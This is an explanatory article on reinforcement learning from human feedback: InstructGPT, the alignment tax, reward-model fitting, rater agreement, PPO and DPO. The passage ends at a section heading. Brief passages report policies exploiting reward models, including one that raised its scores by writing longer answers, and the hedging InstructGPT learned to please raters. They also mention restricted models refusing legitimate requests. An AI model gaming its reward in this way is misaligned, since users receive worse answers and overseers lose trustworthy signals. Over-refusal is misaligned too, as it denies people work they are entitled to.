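# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: why people prefer the resulting language models, and what the training costs in performance

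## What the training aims at, and what counts as a gain or a loss

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare two or more answers to the same request and say which is better, and the training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. Researchers developed the method on simulated robots and Atari games, then used it for models that summarise text. In January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT, a family of models trained this way, the default on its commercial service (*Aligning language models to follow instructions*, 2022). People preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3, the model it was built from. But InstructGPT scored lower than GPT-3 on some standard tests, a kind of loss that researchers call an alignment tax.

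### From predicting text to answering requests

A language model starts as a base model, which learns only to predict the next token, a word or a piece of one, from the text so far. It trains on a very large body of text, much of it from the web. To write, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats. GPT-3 is a base model, and its largest version has 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

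A model that predicts web text well can still respond badly to a request. *OpenAI says its making progress on "The Alignment Problem"* (Jeremy Kahn, Fortune, 2022) gives an example from Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI. Given a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might well continue with similar requests, such as to explain climate change or the big bang to a six-year-old. This is a sensible prediction, since the first request could easily come from a page that lists such exercises. Leike gave much the same explanation in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), where he said the model predicts the pattern the text would follow on some random webpage. InstructGPT replied to the request with a sentence about people going to the Moon and sending back pictures.

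GPT-3 fails here mostly because the prompt doesn't bring out an ability it already has. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT, contains a similar example in French. When asked for a story about a time-travelling frog, GPT-3 responded with three more story requests. The researchers chose the prompt to show this behaviour, and they say GPT-3 can do such tasks if the user words the prompt more carefully. One common way is to put a few worked examples before the real question, which is called "few-shot" prompting ("zero-shot" prompting uses no examples). OpenAI described InstructGPT's training as a way to unlock abilities that GPT-3 already had.

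The simplest remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model trains on those answers and learns to imitate them. RLHF usually takes the SFT model as its starting point and adds three steps:

1. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and a person judges which of them is better. Each such judgement between two answers is a comparison.
2. A second model, the reward model, trains on the comparisons. It learns to give every answer a score, such that the gap between two scores predicts which answer a person would choose.
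3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. At this stage researchers call the language model the policy and treat it as a probability distribution over possible answers.

For the third step, OpenAI used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). OpenAI also kept a fixed copy of the SFT model as a reference and subtracted a penalty from the reward as the policy moved away from it. The size of the penalty depends on the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. In a variant called PPO-ptx, the model also keeps training on some of GPT-3's original text, and Ouyang and colleagues normally use "InstructGPT" to mean this variant. Many later projects instead use direct preference optimisation (DPO),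 which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

### Three things called alignment

In this literature, "aligned" can mean that raters prefer a model's answers, that the model does what its user intends, or that it is helpful, honest and harmless.

Ouyang and colleagues say they aim to train models to follow the user's intention, which includes both the explicit instruction and things the user would take for granted, such as that the answer be true. A related idea, intent alignment, is more demanding about motives. In *AI alignment landscape*, Paul Christiano (2019) distinguished it from competence, and in a comment there the researcher Rohin Shah described it as building systems that are trying to do what we want. A system could be aligned in this sense and still give a poor answer because it lacked the skill.

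Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) define an aligned AI as one that is helpful, honest and harmless, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They chose these three words because they are simple and memorable, and acknowledged that the criteria can conflict, most obviously when a user wants help with something that would hurt others.

RLHF directly optimises only the reward model's prediction of what raters prefer. The raters for InstructGPT were about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, who agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. OpenAI's researchers wrote the raters' instructions. OpenAI's customers supplied most of the prompts, so the raters had to guess what those customers wanted. Ouyang and colleagues say they aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group of people, and they do not claim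 to have aligned it to "human values" at large.

In practice, the three meanings can conflict. When the researchers asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that nobody could predict this accurately and listed the factors involved, though the pumpkin would very probably burst. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model hedges because they told raters to reward epistemic humility. It plausibly learned to give answers that raters would approve of, even when they were less useful to the user. By contrast, when a prompt asked for biased and offensive text, InstructGPT followed the instruction at the expense of harmlessness, producing more toxic output than GPT-3 models of the same size. OpenAI deliberately used different criteria for training and final evaluation, asking raters to put helpfulness to the user first in training, and truthfulness and harmlessness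 first in the evaluation.

Testing a model's honesty would mean comparing what it writes with what it believes, and nobody could determine what GPT-3 believed. Ouyang and colleagues instead measured whether its statements were true. The usual measure of success for RLHF is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which people prefer one model's answer to another's. The win rate is good evidence of what raters prefer but weaker evidence of what users intend, and it can't replace separate tests of truthfulness and harm.

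### The alignment tax

Broadly, an alignment tax is anything extra spent or given up to align an AI system. Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* traces the phrase to a talk Christiano gave in August 2019, in which he credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano used the phrase to mean the gap between an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and one that is simply competent.

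Yudkowsky himself was concerned with time. In *Aligning adds time*, he argues that a careful project to build an advanced AI would take at least 50% or two years longer, whichever is less, than one that cut every corner, even with the same ideas and computing power. He argues mainly by analogy with other engineering. Rockets would cost far less to design if it didn't matter whether they exploded, and he sees no reason for AI to be an exception.

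In the LessWrong forum's entry *alignment tax*, the two extremes are no tax, where nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system, and the maximum tax, where an aligned system is useless. For the cases in between, Christiano suggests making developers willing to accept the tax and finding techniques that lower it.

People who train language models then narrowed the term to something they could measure. Askell and colleagues compared test scores with and without a long prompt of example conversations, and wrote of "alignment taxes/bonuses" because some scores rose. Ouyang and colleagues applied the term to the drop in benchmark scores after RLHF, and most papers still use it that way.

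In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike distinguished the older and newer senses of "alignment tax". A performance tax means that the aligned model performs worse on some task than the unaligned one. Development taxes cover the researchers' time, the computing and the pay of the people who give feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time between having a pretrained model and having one aligned well enough to release.

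Leike would rather measure the performance tax in computing than in benchmark points. The tax is then the extra computing the aligned model needs, when it answers, to get back from Z′ to Z. If the model must always write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. For a model that needs four answers on 10% of its tasks, Leike puts the tax at 40%, but a reader commenting on *Linkpost: Jan Leike on three kinds of alignment taxes* corrected this to 30%. Four times the computing on 10% of tasks and the normal amount on the other 90% comes to 130% of the original. The measure appeals to anyone who pays for computing, but it assumes that more attempts can recover the lost ability and that something can pick out the good attempt.

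InstructGPT gives a fair idea of the development cost. Ouyang and colleagues report computing in petaflop/s-days, each the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for a full day:

| 175-billion-parameter model | Training compute (petaflop/s-days) | Share of GPT-3's |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (base model) | 3,640 | 100% |
| SFT model | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| InstructGPT (PPO-ptx) | 60 | 1.6% |

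RLHF took about twelve times as much computing as supervised fine-tuning, but both took only a tiny fraction of what pretraining did. Including software, researchers and hired raters, Leike guessed very roughly that InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3. Most of that cost doesn't depend on the size of the model, so it should be a smaller share of the total for a larger model. OpenAI took about nine months to go through the whole process the first time. By the time Leike wrote, the company could reuse enough data and code to get a pretty good model in three. He warned against extrapolating from this, because more capable models will need different techniques once people struggle to judge their work.

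All three costs matter because they can discourage adoption. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, since customers can easily switch to a rival whose model is less aligned but better at what they need. But he also thought alignment made models much more usable overall for most purposes, which amounts to a negative tax. Base models are hard to steer, and most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to base models of similar size. Standard benchmarks mostly don't measure this gain. They can also miss the loss when a model with content restrictions refuses a legitimate request.

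### A loss compared with what?

Leike's definition of a performance tax needs an unaligned baseline, and more than one model could serve as that baseline. Ouyang and colleagues tested their 175-billion-parameter models on DROP, a reading test whose questions require some reasoning about a passage. The score measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 27.53, the SFT model 15.79 and InstructGPT 15.23. InstructGPT therefore lost about 12 points over the whole course of training, measured against GPT-3, and about half a point after supervised fine-tuning, measured against the SFT model.

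With four further passages and their questions included in the prompt as examples, GPT-3 scored 35.27 on DROP and the SFT model 35.85, so the 12-point loss from supervised fine-tuning disappeared. Plausibly, the SFT model could still read the passages and had only stopped giving answers in the short form that DROP expects (such as "25 to 44"), though the scores alone can't establish that. On QuAC, a test made of linked questions about a passage, whether InstructGPT gained or lost depends on the baseline. With examples, it scored 46.99, which was higher than GPT-3's 45.38 but lower than the SFT model's 48.77.

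*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reserves "alignment tax" for an ability that training has suppressed but that a few examples or a better prompt can bring back. If the ability is gone and the model has also become worse at predicting its original training text, the guide calls that forgetting. The distinction is useful, but it isn't standard usage. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (Kim, Lian and colleagues, 2026) treats the tax as a form of forgetting.

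The baseline varies just as much in recent work. Kim and colleagues subtract the trained model's average benchmark score from that of the reference model, the one from which preference training starts. This leaves out any performance lost during supervised fine-tuning, which on DROP without examples would have been nearly all of InstructGPT's loss. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define the tax relative to the pretrained model. However, their experiments start from "Instruct" versions of the Qwen and Llama models, whose developers had already trained them to follow instructions, so they measure only the additional loss from safety training.

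The format of a test can affect scores more than the alignment method does. On Lambada, a word-prediction test, Askell and colleagues found that their alignment prompt lowered scores slightly, while formatting details had a much larger effect. It therefore helps to hold such details fixed. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) gives every model the same few-shot examples, and reports a "safety tax" of 2 to 4 percentage points. That figure is an average over benchmarks, and an average can hide large differences between tasks. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), DPO training lowered scores by 0.55 points on information extraction, 3.52 on a task requiring JSON output, and 30.16 on a routing task, so the mean loss of about 11 points is far from the loss on any of the three.

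## Collecting comparisons and fitting a reward model

During RLHF, every answer the policy writes needs a score. InstructGPT's training run produced about 256,000 answers, and having people judge each one would have been far too slow. A reward model therefore scores the answers in place of human raters. The rest of the training depends on how well it predicts the raters' choices and on who those raters are.

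### Why people compare answers

Choosing the better of two answers usually takes less time and skill than writing a good one. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts. They expect reward models to be most useful where good demonstrations are very hard or slow to write. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an Anthropic study, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) similarly say that human feedback should help most where people have complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to turn into rules.

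Asking raters to compare answers, rather than give each one a mark, avoids the problem that some raters mark more strictly than others. A strict rater and a generous one may give the same answer a 4 and a 6 while agreeing on which of two answers is better. Comparisons also fit naturally into statistical models of choice, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. However, a comparison doesn't show whether either answer is any good.

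For InstructGPT, raters ranked between 4 and 9 answers to each prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so 4 answers yield 6 comparisons and 9 yield 36. About 33,000 training prompts therefore gave between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, before OpenAI removed ties. Each answer appears in several of these pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. They fixed this by training on all the pairs from a prompt together, which also meant that the model had to process each answer only once.

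Anthropic's workers chatted with a model. At each turn they saw two replies, picked the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from that reply. In a separate task they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply.

### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each answer to a prompt has a hidden score, r, and that the scores of two answers determine how likely a person is to prefer one of them:

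P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r(A)) leaves only the difference between the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))] = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training looks for scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If the choices are independent, their joint probability is the product of the individual probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns that product into a sum, and reversing the sign turns the search for a maximum into a search for a minimum. The loss for one comparison is then:

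loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Suppose the reward model scores response A one point above response B. Since exp(−1) is about 0.37, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 1/1.37, or 73%. The loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B.

| Score of A minus score of B | Predicted preference for A | Loss if the rater chose A | Loss if the rater chose B |
|---|---|---|---|
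| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

Confident wrong predictions add a lot to the loss, which keeps the gaps small where people disagree. If 73 out of 100 raters choose A, the average loss is lowest at a gap of about 1. A wider gap would reduce the loss on those 73 choices by less than it would increase the loss on the other 27.

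This formula's predictions depend only on the difference between two answers' scores. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes no prediction, so the training leaves the zero point undetermined. Ouyang and colleagues set it afterwards, so that answers written by their raters scored zero on average. Scores for different prompts aren't directly comparable either, because raters only compared answers to the same prompt. For two answers to the same prompt, a given gap in score always predicts the same chance that a rater will prefer the higher-scoring one. Bai and colleagues calculate that a gap of one point is equivalent to about 174 points on the Elo scale used for chess ratings.

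Bai and colleagues also compared the predicted probabilities with people's choices. A reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons was very well calibrated: when it gave an answer a 73% chance of being preferred, people preferred that answer about 73% of the time. One trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness was slightly underconfident. Accuracy fell when both answers had high scores, which is a concern because RLHF trains the policy to produce high-scoring answers.

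### How consistently people choose

Two people choosing at random would agree half the time. Real raters do better than that, but not by a huge margin:

| Study | Whose choices | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Labellers and researchers | 77% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers with one another | 73% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Labellers who supplied training data | 72.6% |
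| Ouyang and colleagues | Held-out labellers, who supplied none | 77.3% |
| Bai and colleagues | Researchers and crowdworkers | about 63% |

I wouldn't read this as a ranking of the three projects.

The 77% comes from summaries by a single model, and Stiennon and colleagues estimate 73% over the whole training set. They trained their labellers to agree with the researchers, gave them regular feedback and dismissed the weakest performers. Anthropic picked workers mainly for the quality of their writing and never filtered them by agreement. Its 63% comes from about 320 comparisons, which Bai and colleagues suspect were a poor sample.

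Labellers disagree partly because some choices are hard. In the summarisation work, agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labellers on the hardest pairs to 85% for the best labellers on the easiest. Researchers who discussed a comparison reached about 95% agreement, which suggests that they had often missed something or read the comparison differently, though discussion can also make people conform. Taking the majority choice of three labellers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one judgement per pair so that they could cover more pairs.

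High agreement isn't always desirable, because the reward model may learn little from the pairs that are easiest to agree on. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested this on the same summarisation data. They trained four reward models on 2,000 comparisons each, one using the pairs with the highest agreement, one the pairs with the lowest, one a spread of agreement levels, and one a random sample. The spread gave the most accurate reward model, and the low-agreement pairs gave by far the least accurate. Stiennon and colleagues likewise found that removing low-confidence judgements made their reward model less accurate.

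### How accurate reward models become

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether reward models learn more than the habits of particular labellers. They divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on data from four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 72.4% of choices by labellers in the training groups and 69.6% of choices by those in the held-out group. This small drop suggests that most of what the models learned carries over to new labellers, at least those hired in the same way.

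Neither figure could have reached 100%, because the raters disagree. If raters are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on all the others, 73% agreement limits a reward model to 73% accuracy. If every pair is equally hard, the limit is about 84%, because two people who each pick the more popular answer 84% of the time will agree about 73% of the time. So 72.4% could be close to the limit or well below it.

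Reward models become more accurate with more data and more parameters, but slowly. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data added about 1.1 percentage points of accuracy, and doubling the model's size added about 1.8. At those rates, a gain of five points would take about 23 times as many comparisons or a model about seven times as large. Bai and colleagues found broadly similar trends in models of up to 52 billion parameters, with some irregularities.

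OpenAI used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for its 175-billion-parameter policy, partly because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model was less stable. More recent work has used larger reward models. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a 72-billion-parameter reward model produced a better policy than a 7-billion-parameter one. The policy trained with the smaller model raised its scores largely by writing longer answers.

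Reward models can detect fairly subtle distinctions. When people made small edits to improve a summary, Stiennon and colleagues' 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, while human evaluators preferred it 84.1% of the time. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the model scored the correct version higher 97.2% of the time.

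Honesty was harder to assess reliably, both with human raters and with a reward model. Anthropic's reward model scored 86% on a set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, where people averaged 75%. But in its three most confident errors, it scored a thorough, misleading answer above an admission of ignorance. The raters often preferred answers with web links that didn't work, although Anthropic had told them that lying isn't helpful.

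### Whose preferences the model learns

Nineteen of InstructGPT's roughly 40 labellers answered a voluntary survey. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three-quarters were under 35, none was over 64, and almost 90% had a university degree. Among 21 labellers in the earlier summarisation project, 45% were American and 30% Filipino. Anthropic recruited mostly US-based workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. When it reviewed them, about 20 had produced roughly 80% of the data.

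The researchers' preferences also influence the comparisons. OpenAI wrote the labellers' instructions and answered their questions about difficult cases. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) notes that it also selected labellers partly for agreement with its own researchers, with a rough cutoff of 75%. Anthropic mostly let workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, which gave its researchers less influence over individual choices and a small group of prolific workers more.

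The Bradley–Terry model then combines all the raters' preferences into one score. If 60 out of 100 raters want brief answers and 40 want detailed ones, the reward model will score brief answers about 0.4 higher. It would learn the same gap if all 100 raters slightly preferred brevity, each choosing the brief answer 60% of the time. In both cases, training that simply raises the score favours brief answers for everyone, including, in the first case, the 40 who wanted detail. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the average preference may be the wrong target, for instance when a text mainly affects a minority group.

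*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes two limits of this approach. First, preferences can run in a circle. Someone may prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for clarity, and C to A for brevity, and no set of scores can reproduce that cycle. Second, if raters differ in their tastes, researchers can't infer the mix of tastes from pairwise choices alone. They need rankings of at least three answers. InstructGPT's raters provided such rankings, but OpenAI split them into pairs and fitted a single score.

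How much this matters in practice depends on how much people differ. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 95 papers and concluded that it was still unclear how to collect feedback without bias, especially on subjective values. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites a later project, PRISM, which found that the preferences of 1,500 people from 75 countries were subjective and depended on context.

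*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) compares five ways of handling disagreement among raters. All five reduced toxic output, but keeping every rating or averaging them reduced it more than taking a majority vote or keeping only unanimous cases. This is decent evidence that disagreement contains useful information. Lower toxicity doesn't show that people in the minority liked the resulting model better.

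*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) makes a more radical proposal to learn several reward functions that together reflect the spread of opinion, and to train a separate policy on each. This preserves the disagreement, but someone still has to decide which policy answers which user.

### Whether a better reward model trains a better policy

Researchers usually test a reward model by measuring how often it picks the better answer from pairs where the better one is known. RewardBench, an early and widely used benchmark, works this way. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version in which most questions have one right answer among four. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original.

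Benchmark scores predicted how well reward models performed in best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. Across 113 reward models, each choosing from 16 answers, the scores had a correlation of 0.87 with performance on other tasks.

The benchmark was much less informative for PPO. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before PPO training and roughly 60 after training with a suitable reward model, whether that reward model had scored 49.8 or 68.5 on the benchmark. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped, because they came from a different starting model than the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the recipe of a good reward model instead of using the finished model.

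Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer a partial explanation. Best-of-N needs only the right ranking, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. A reward model that always ranks answers correctly but gives them nearly identical scores provides almost no signal to learn from. Razin and colleagues measure this spread by the variance of the scores across the policy's own answers, and prove that when the variance is low, training must be slow, however accurate the reward model is.

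In one set of experiments, a perfectly accurate reward model whose scores had low variance improved the policy more slowly than reward models that ranked only 59–66% of the policy's answers correctly. Improvement correlated with variance at 0.83 and with a combination of variance and accuracy at 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models and one pass through the training prompts. Accuracy matters more over longer training, because a policy can exploit an inaccurate reward model's mistakes.

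*R-Align* (2026) also found that reward models with similar benchmark scores can produce very different policies. It used two such models to train copies of the same policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy's performance collapsed across general knowledge, science, coding and instruction-following. Better benchmarks may predict policy quality more accurately. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, reports a much closer match between its scores and the quality of the resulting policies. For now, a high benchmark score is a reason to try a reward model, but only a training run can show whether it works.

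### When a model does the comparing

Language models now do some of the work that human raters did for InstructGPT. According to Malik and colleagues, the preference data for a reward model can come from people, another language model's judgements, or automatic checks against a known answer. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) also lists AI judges that supply the reward directly, and signals from the model itself, such as its certainty or the consensus among its answers.

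A general-purpose language model can judge responses well. On RewardBench 2, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5%, against 84.1% for the best specialised reward model, and it beat that model on mathematics. But the benchmark relies partly on AI judgements. For its factual-accuracy questions, Malik and colleagues accepted a label when two language models agreed on it, and checked only a sample by hand. If both models make the same mistake, the benchmark can count a wrong answer as right.

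AI judges have also replaced people in research on RLHF. Razin and colleagues used an existing reward model as the "ground truth" in their experiments because human evaluation is expensive. This let them measure the true reward exactly, which no study with human raters can do. But their simulated rater has one fixed set of preferences, while human raters disagree on about a quarter of comparisons. Their results are therefore better evidence of how optimisation works than of what people would prefer.

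The same caution applies to win rates. If an AI judge picks the winner, the win rate measures that judge's preferences, and it is evidence about people's preferences only as far as the two agree. The problem is worse when the same judge also supplied the training comparisons, because the policy may have learned to exploit the judge's errors, and the judge will then score those answers as improvements.

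## Training against the reward, and why it beats imitation

Developers use the reward model's scores to train the language model, called the policy, to write answers that score higher. They also penalise the policy for moving away from the SFT model.

### The objective

Stiennon and colleagues used this reward for an answer y to a given prompt:

R(y) = r(y) − β log [π(y) / ref(y)]

Here r(y) is the reward model's score, π(y) is the probability that the policy writes y, ref(y) is the probability that the reference model writes it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. In Stiennon and colleagues' main runs, β was 0.05. If the policy becomes ten times as likely as the reference model to write an answer, that answer loses 0.05 × ln(10), or about 0.12 points. An answer that becomes less likely than under the reference model gains a little.

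The average of that logarithm over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence from the reference model, in units called nats. Training therefore maximises:

average reward − β × KL(π, ref)

PPO-ptx adds a further term for the probability of pretraining text, which OpenAI introduced to reduce benchmark losses.

The KL penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer, so it keeps trying different ones. The penalty also keeps the policy's answers similar to those the reward model was trained on, since high scores are less reliable outside that range. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the KL divergence reaches a chosen limit.

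### How PPO trains the policy

In supervised fine-tuning, a human-written text tells the algorithm which token should have been more likely at each step. In RLHF there is no such text, only a score for whatever the policy happened to write. PPO uses these scores to estimate which changes to the policy would raise the average reward:

1. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each finished answer, and the reference model supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty.
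3. A value model estimates how much reward to expect from each point in the answer. The difference between what the answer earned and what the value model expected is the advantage.
4. The algorithm makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. The updated policy then writes the next batch.

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of an online book on RLHF, gives the core of the update as:

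change in parameters ∝ advantage × gradient of log π(token | text so far)

The gradient is the direction of parameter change that makes the token more likely. If the value model predicted a reward of 1.5 and the answer received 2, the advantage is 0.5 and the parameters move along the gradient. If the answer received 1, the advantage is −0.5 and they move the opposite way.

Stiennon and colleagues made four passes over each batch of answers. After the first pass, the policy differs slightly from the one that generated them. PPO corrects for this by multiplying each advantage by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one. It also clips the ratio, which removes the incentive to push it beyond a set range. This limits how far one batch can move the policy, while the KL penalty limits the policy's total distance from the reference model.

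This procedure takes a lot of compute and needs four language models: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. Stiennon and colleagues kept the value model's parameters separate from the policy's, because updates to shared parameters could damage the policy early in training. Their runs used a million sampled summaries, and training the 6.7-billion-parameter policy took about 320 GPU-days. A newer algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), drops the value model. Instead, it samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average.

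### The policy with the highest objective

The objective has an exact solution. Written as an average over the policy's answers, it is:

average of { r(y) − β log [π(y) / ref(y)] }

Taking −β outside the brackets and combining the remaining terms into one logarithm gives:

−β × average of log { π(y) / [ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)] }

The quantities ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) don't add up to 1, so they aren't probabilities yet. Let Z be their sum over every possible answer, and divide each by Z to get a proper distribution:

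opt(y) = ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Substituting this into the objective gives:

objective = β log Z − β × KL(π, opt)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy therefore gives each answer a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward/β). *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a compact version of this proof. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), Korbak and colleagues interpret the result as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

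Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers:

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Best probability, β = 1 | Best probability, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.10 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

With β at 1, the three weights are 0.6 × 1 = 0.60, 0.3 × 2.72 = 0.82 and 0.1 × 7.39 = 0.74. Dividing each weight by their sum, 2.15, gives the probabilities in the table. The average reward rises from 0.5 to 1.06, and the KL divergence is 0.30 nats. With β at 0.5, the average reward rises to 1.59 and the KL divergence to 1.06 nats.

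Always writing C would earn the full reward of 2, but the KL divergence from the reference model would be log 10, or 2.30 nats. With β at 1, the objective would be 2 − 2.30 = −0.30. The unchanged reference model scores 0.5, and the best policy scores 0.77.

Nobody can calculate Z for real answers, because that would require scoring every text the model could write. PPO instead uses sampled answers to approach the best policy.

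### DPO: the same solution without a reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, avoided calculating Z by rearranging the formula. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives:

r(y) = β log [opt(y) / ref(y)] + β log Z

Z is the same for every answer to a given prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two answers' rewards, so Z cancels. In the example with β at 1, the logarithms of opt(y)/ref(y) are −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23. These are the original rewards of 0, 1 and 2, each lowered by log Z, so the gaps between them are unchanged.

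The policy's own probabilities can therefore play the part of a reward model. DPO puts them into the loss that normally trains the reward model:

loss = −log σ( β log [π(preferred) / ref(preferred)] − β log [π(rejected) / ref(rejected)] )

Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The update is large when the policy's implied rewards rank the pair wrongly and small when they already rank it correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

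DPO in this form needs only the policy and the reference model, and it samples no new answers during training. Rafailov and colleagues tested it on models of up to 6 billion parameters, and it matched or beat PPO on summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

### Fresh answers or a fixed set

DPO normally trains offline, on comparisons collected beforehand, while PPO trains online, on answers the current policy has just written. But researchers can also run DPO online by having the policy write new answers, using a reward model to pick a better and a worse one, and applying the DPO loss to that pair. Comparing online and offline DPO is a fair test because only the source of the answers changes.

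In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind compared online and offline training using a loss similar to DPO's. They used an 11-billion-parameter preference model in place of human raters, and four datasets covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. Online training usually did better at equal KL divergence from the SFT model. Its best policy also beat the best offline one on every dataset, although the difference was small for harmlessness and chat. The researchers tried many settings for offline training and only one for online training, so tuning doesn't explain the result.

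Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, found a similar gap on Reddit summaries. They used the DPO loss, the same settings and the same number of training steps for both online and offline training. For online training, the policy generated 25 summaries per post, and the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest formed the new pair. Online training's win rate was roughly 10 to 12 percentage points higher, with GPT-4o as the judge. An online round also improved a policy that had already finished offline DPO, although it used no new human comparisons.

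At Meta, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied how often they refreshed the model that writes the training answers. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that its developers had already trained to follow instructions. They ran separate experiments for chat, with a reward model, and for mathematics, with an automatic check of the final answer:

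| Training | AlpacaEval win rate | Arena-Hard score | Math500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.3% | 32.0 | 47.4% |
| Offline DPO | 53.2% | 39.4 | 53.7% |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 steps | 81.6% | 61.1 | 57.2% |
| Online DPO, refreshed every step | 83.1% | 62.8 | 58.7% |
| GRPO | 75.2% | 59.1 | 58.1% |

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard both use a language model as the judge, here a version of GPT-4. With GPT-4o as the judge, the AlpacaEval win rates were lower, but the offline method still did far worse. On mathematics, updating the model that generates the answers only every 100 steps gave 58.9%, so the answers needn't come from exactly the current policy. The choice between DPO and GRPO mattered much less than the choice between fixed and fresh answers.

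None of these comparisons used human raters, but in all of them, most of the advantage of PPO-style training over ordinary DPO could come from using newly generated answers.

### What imitation gets wrong

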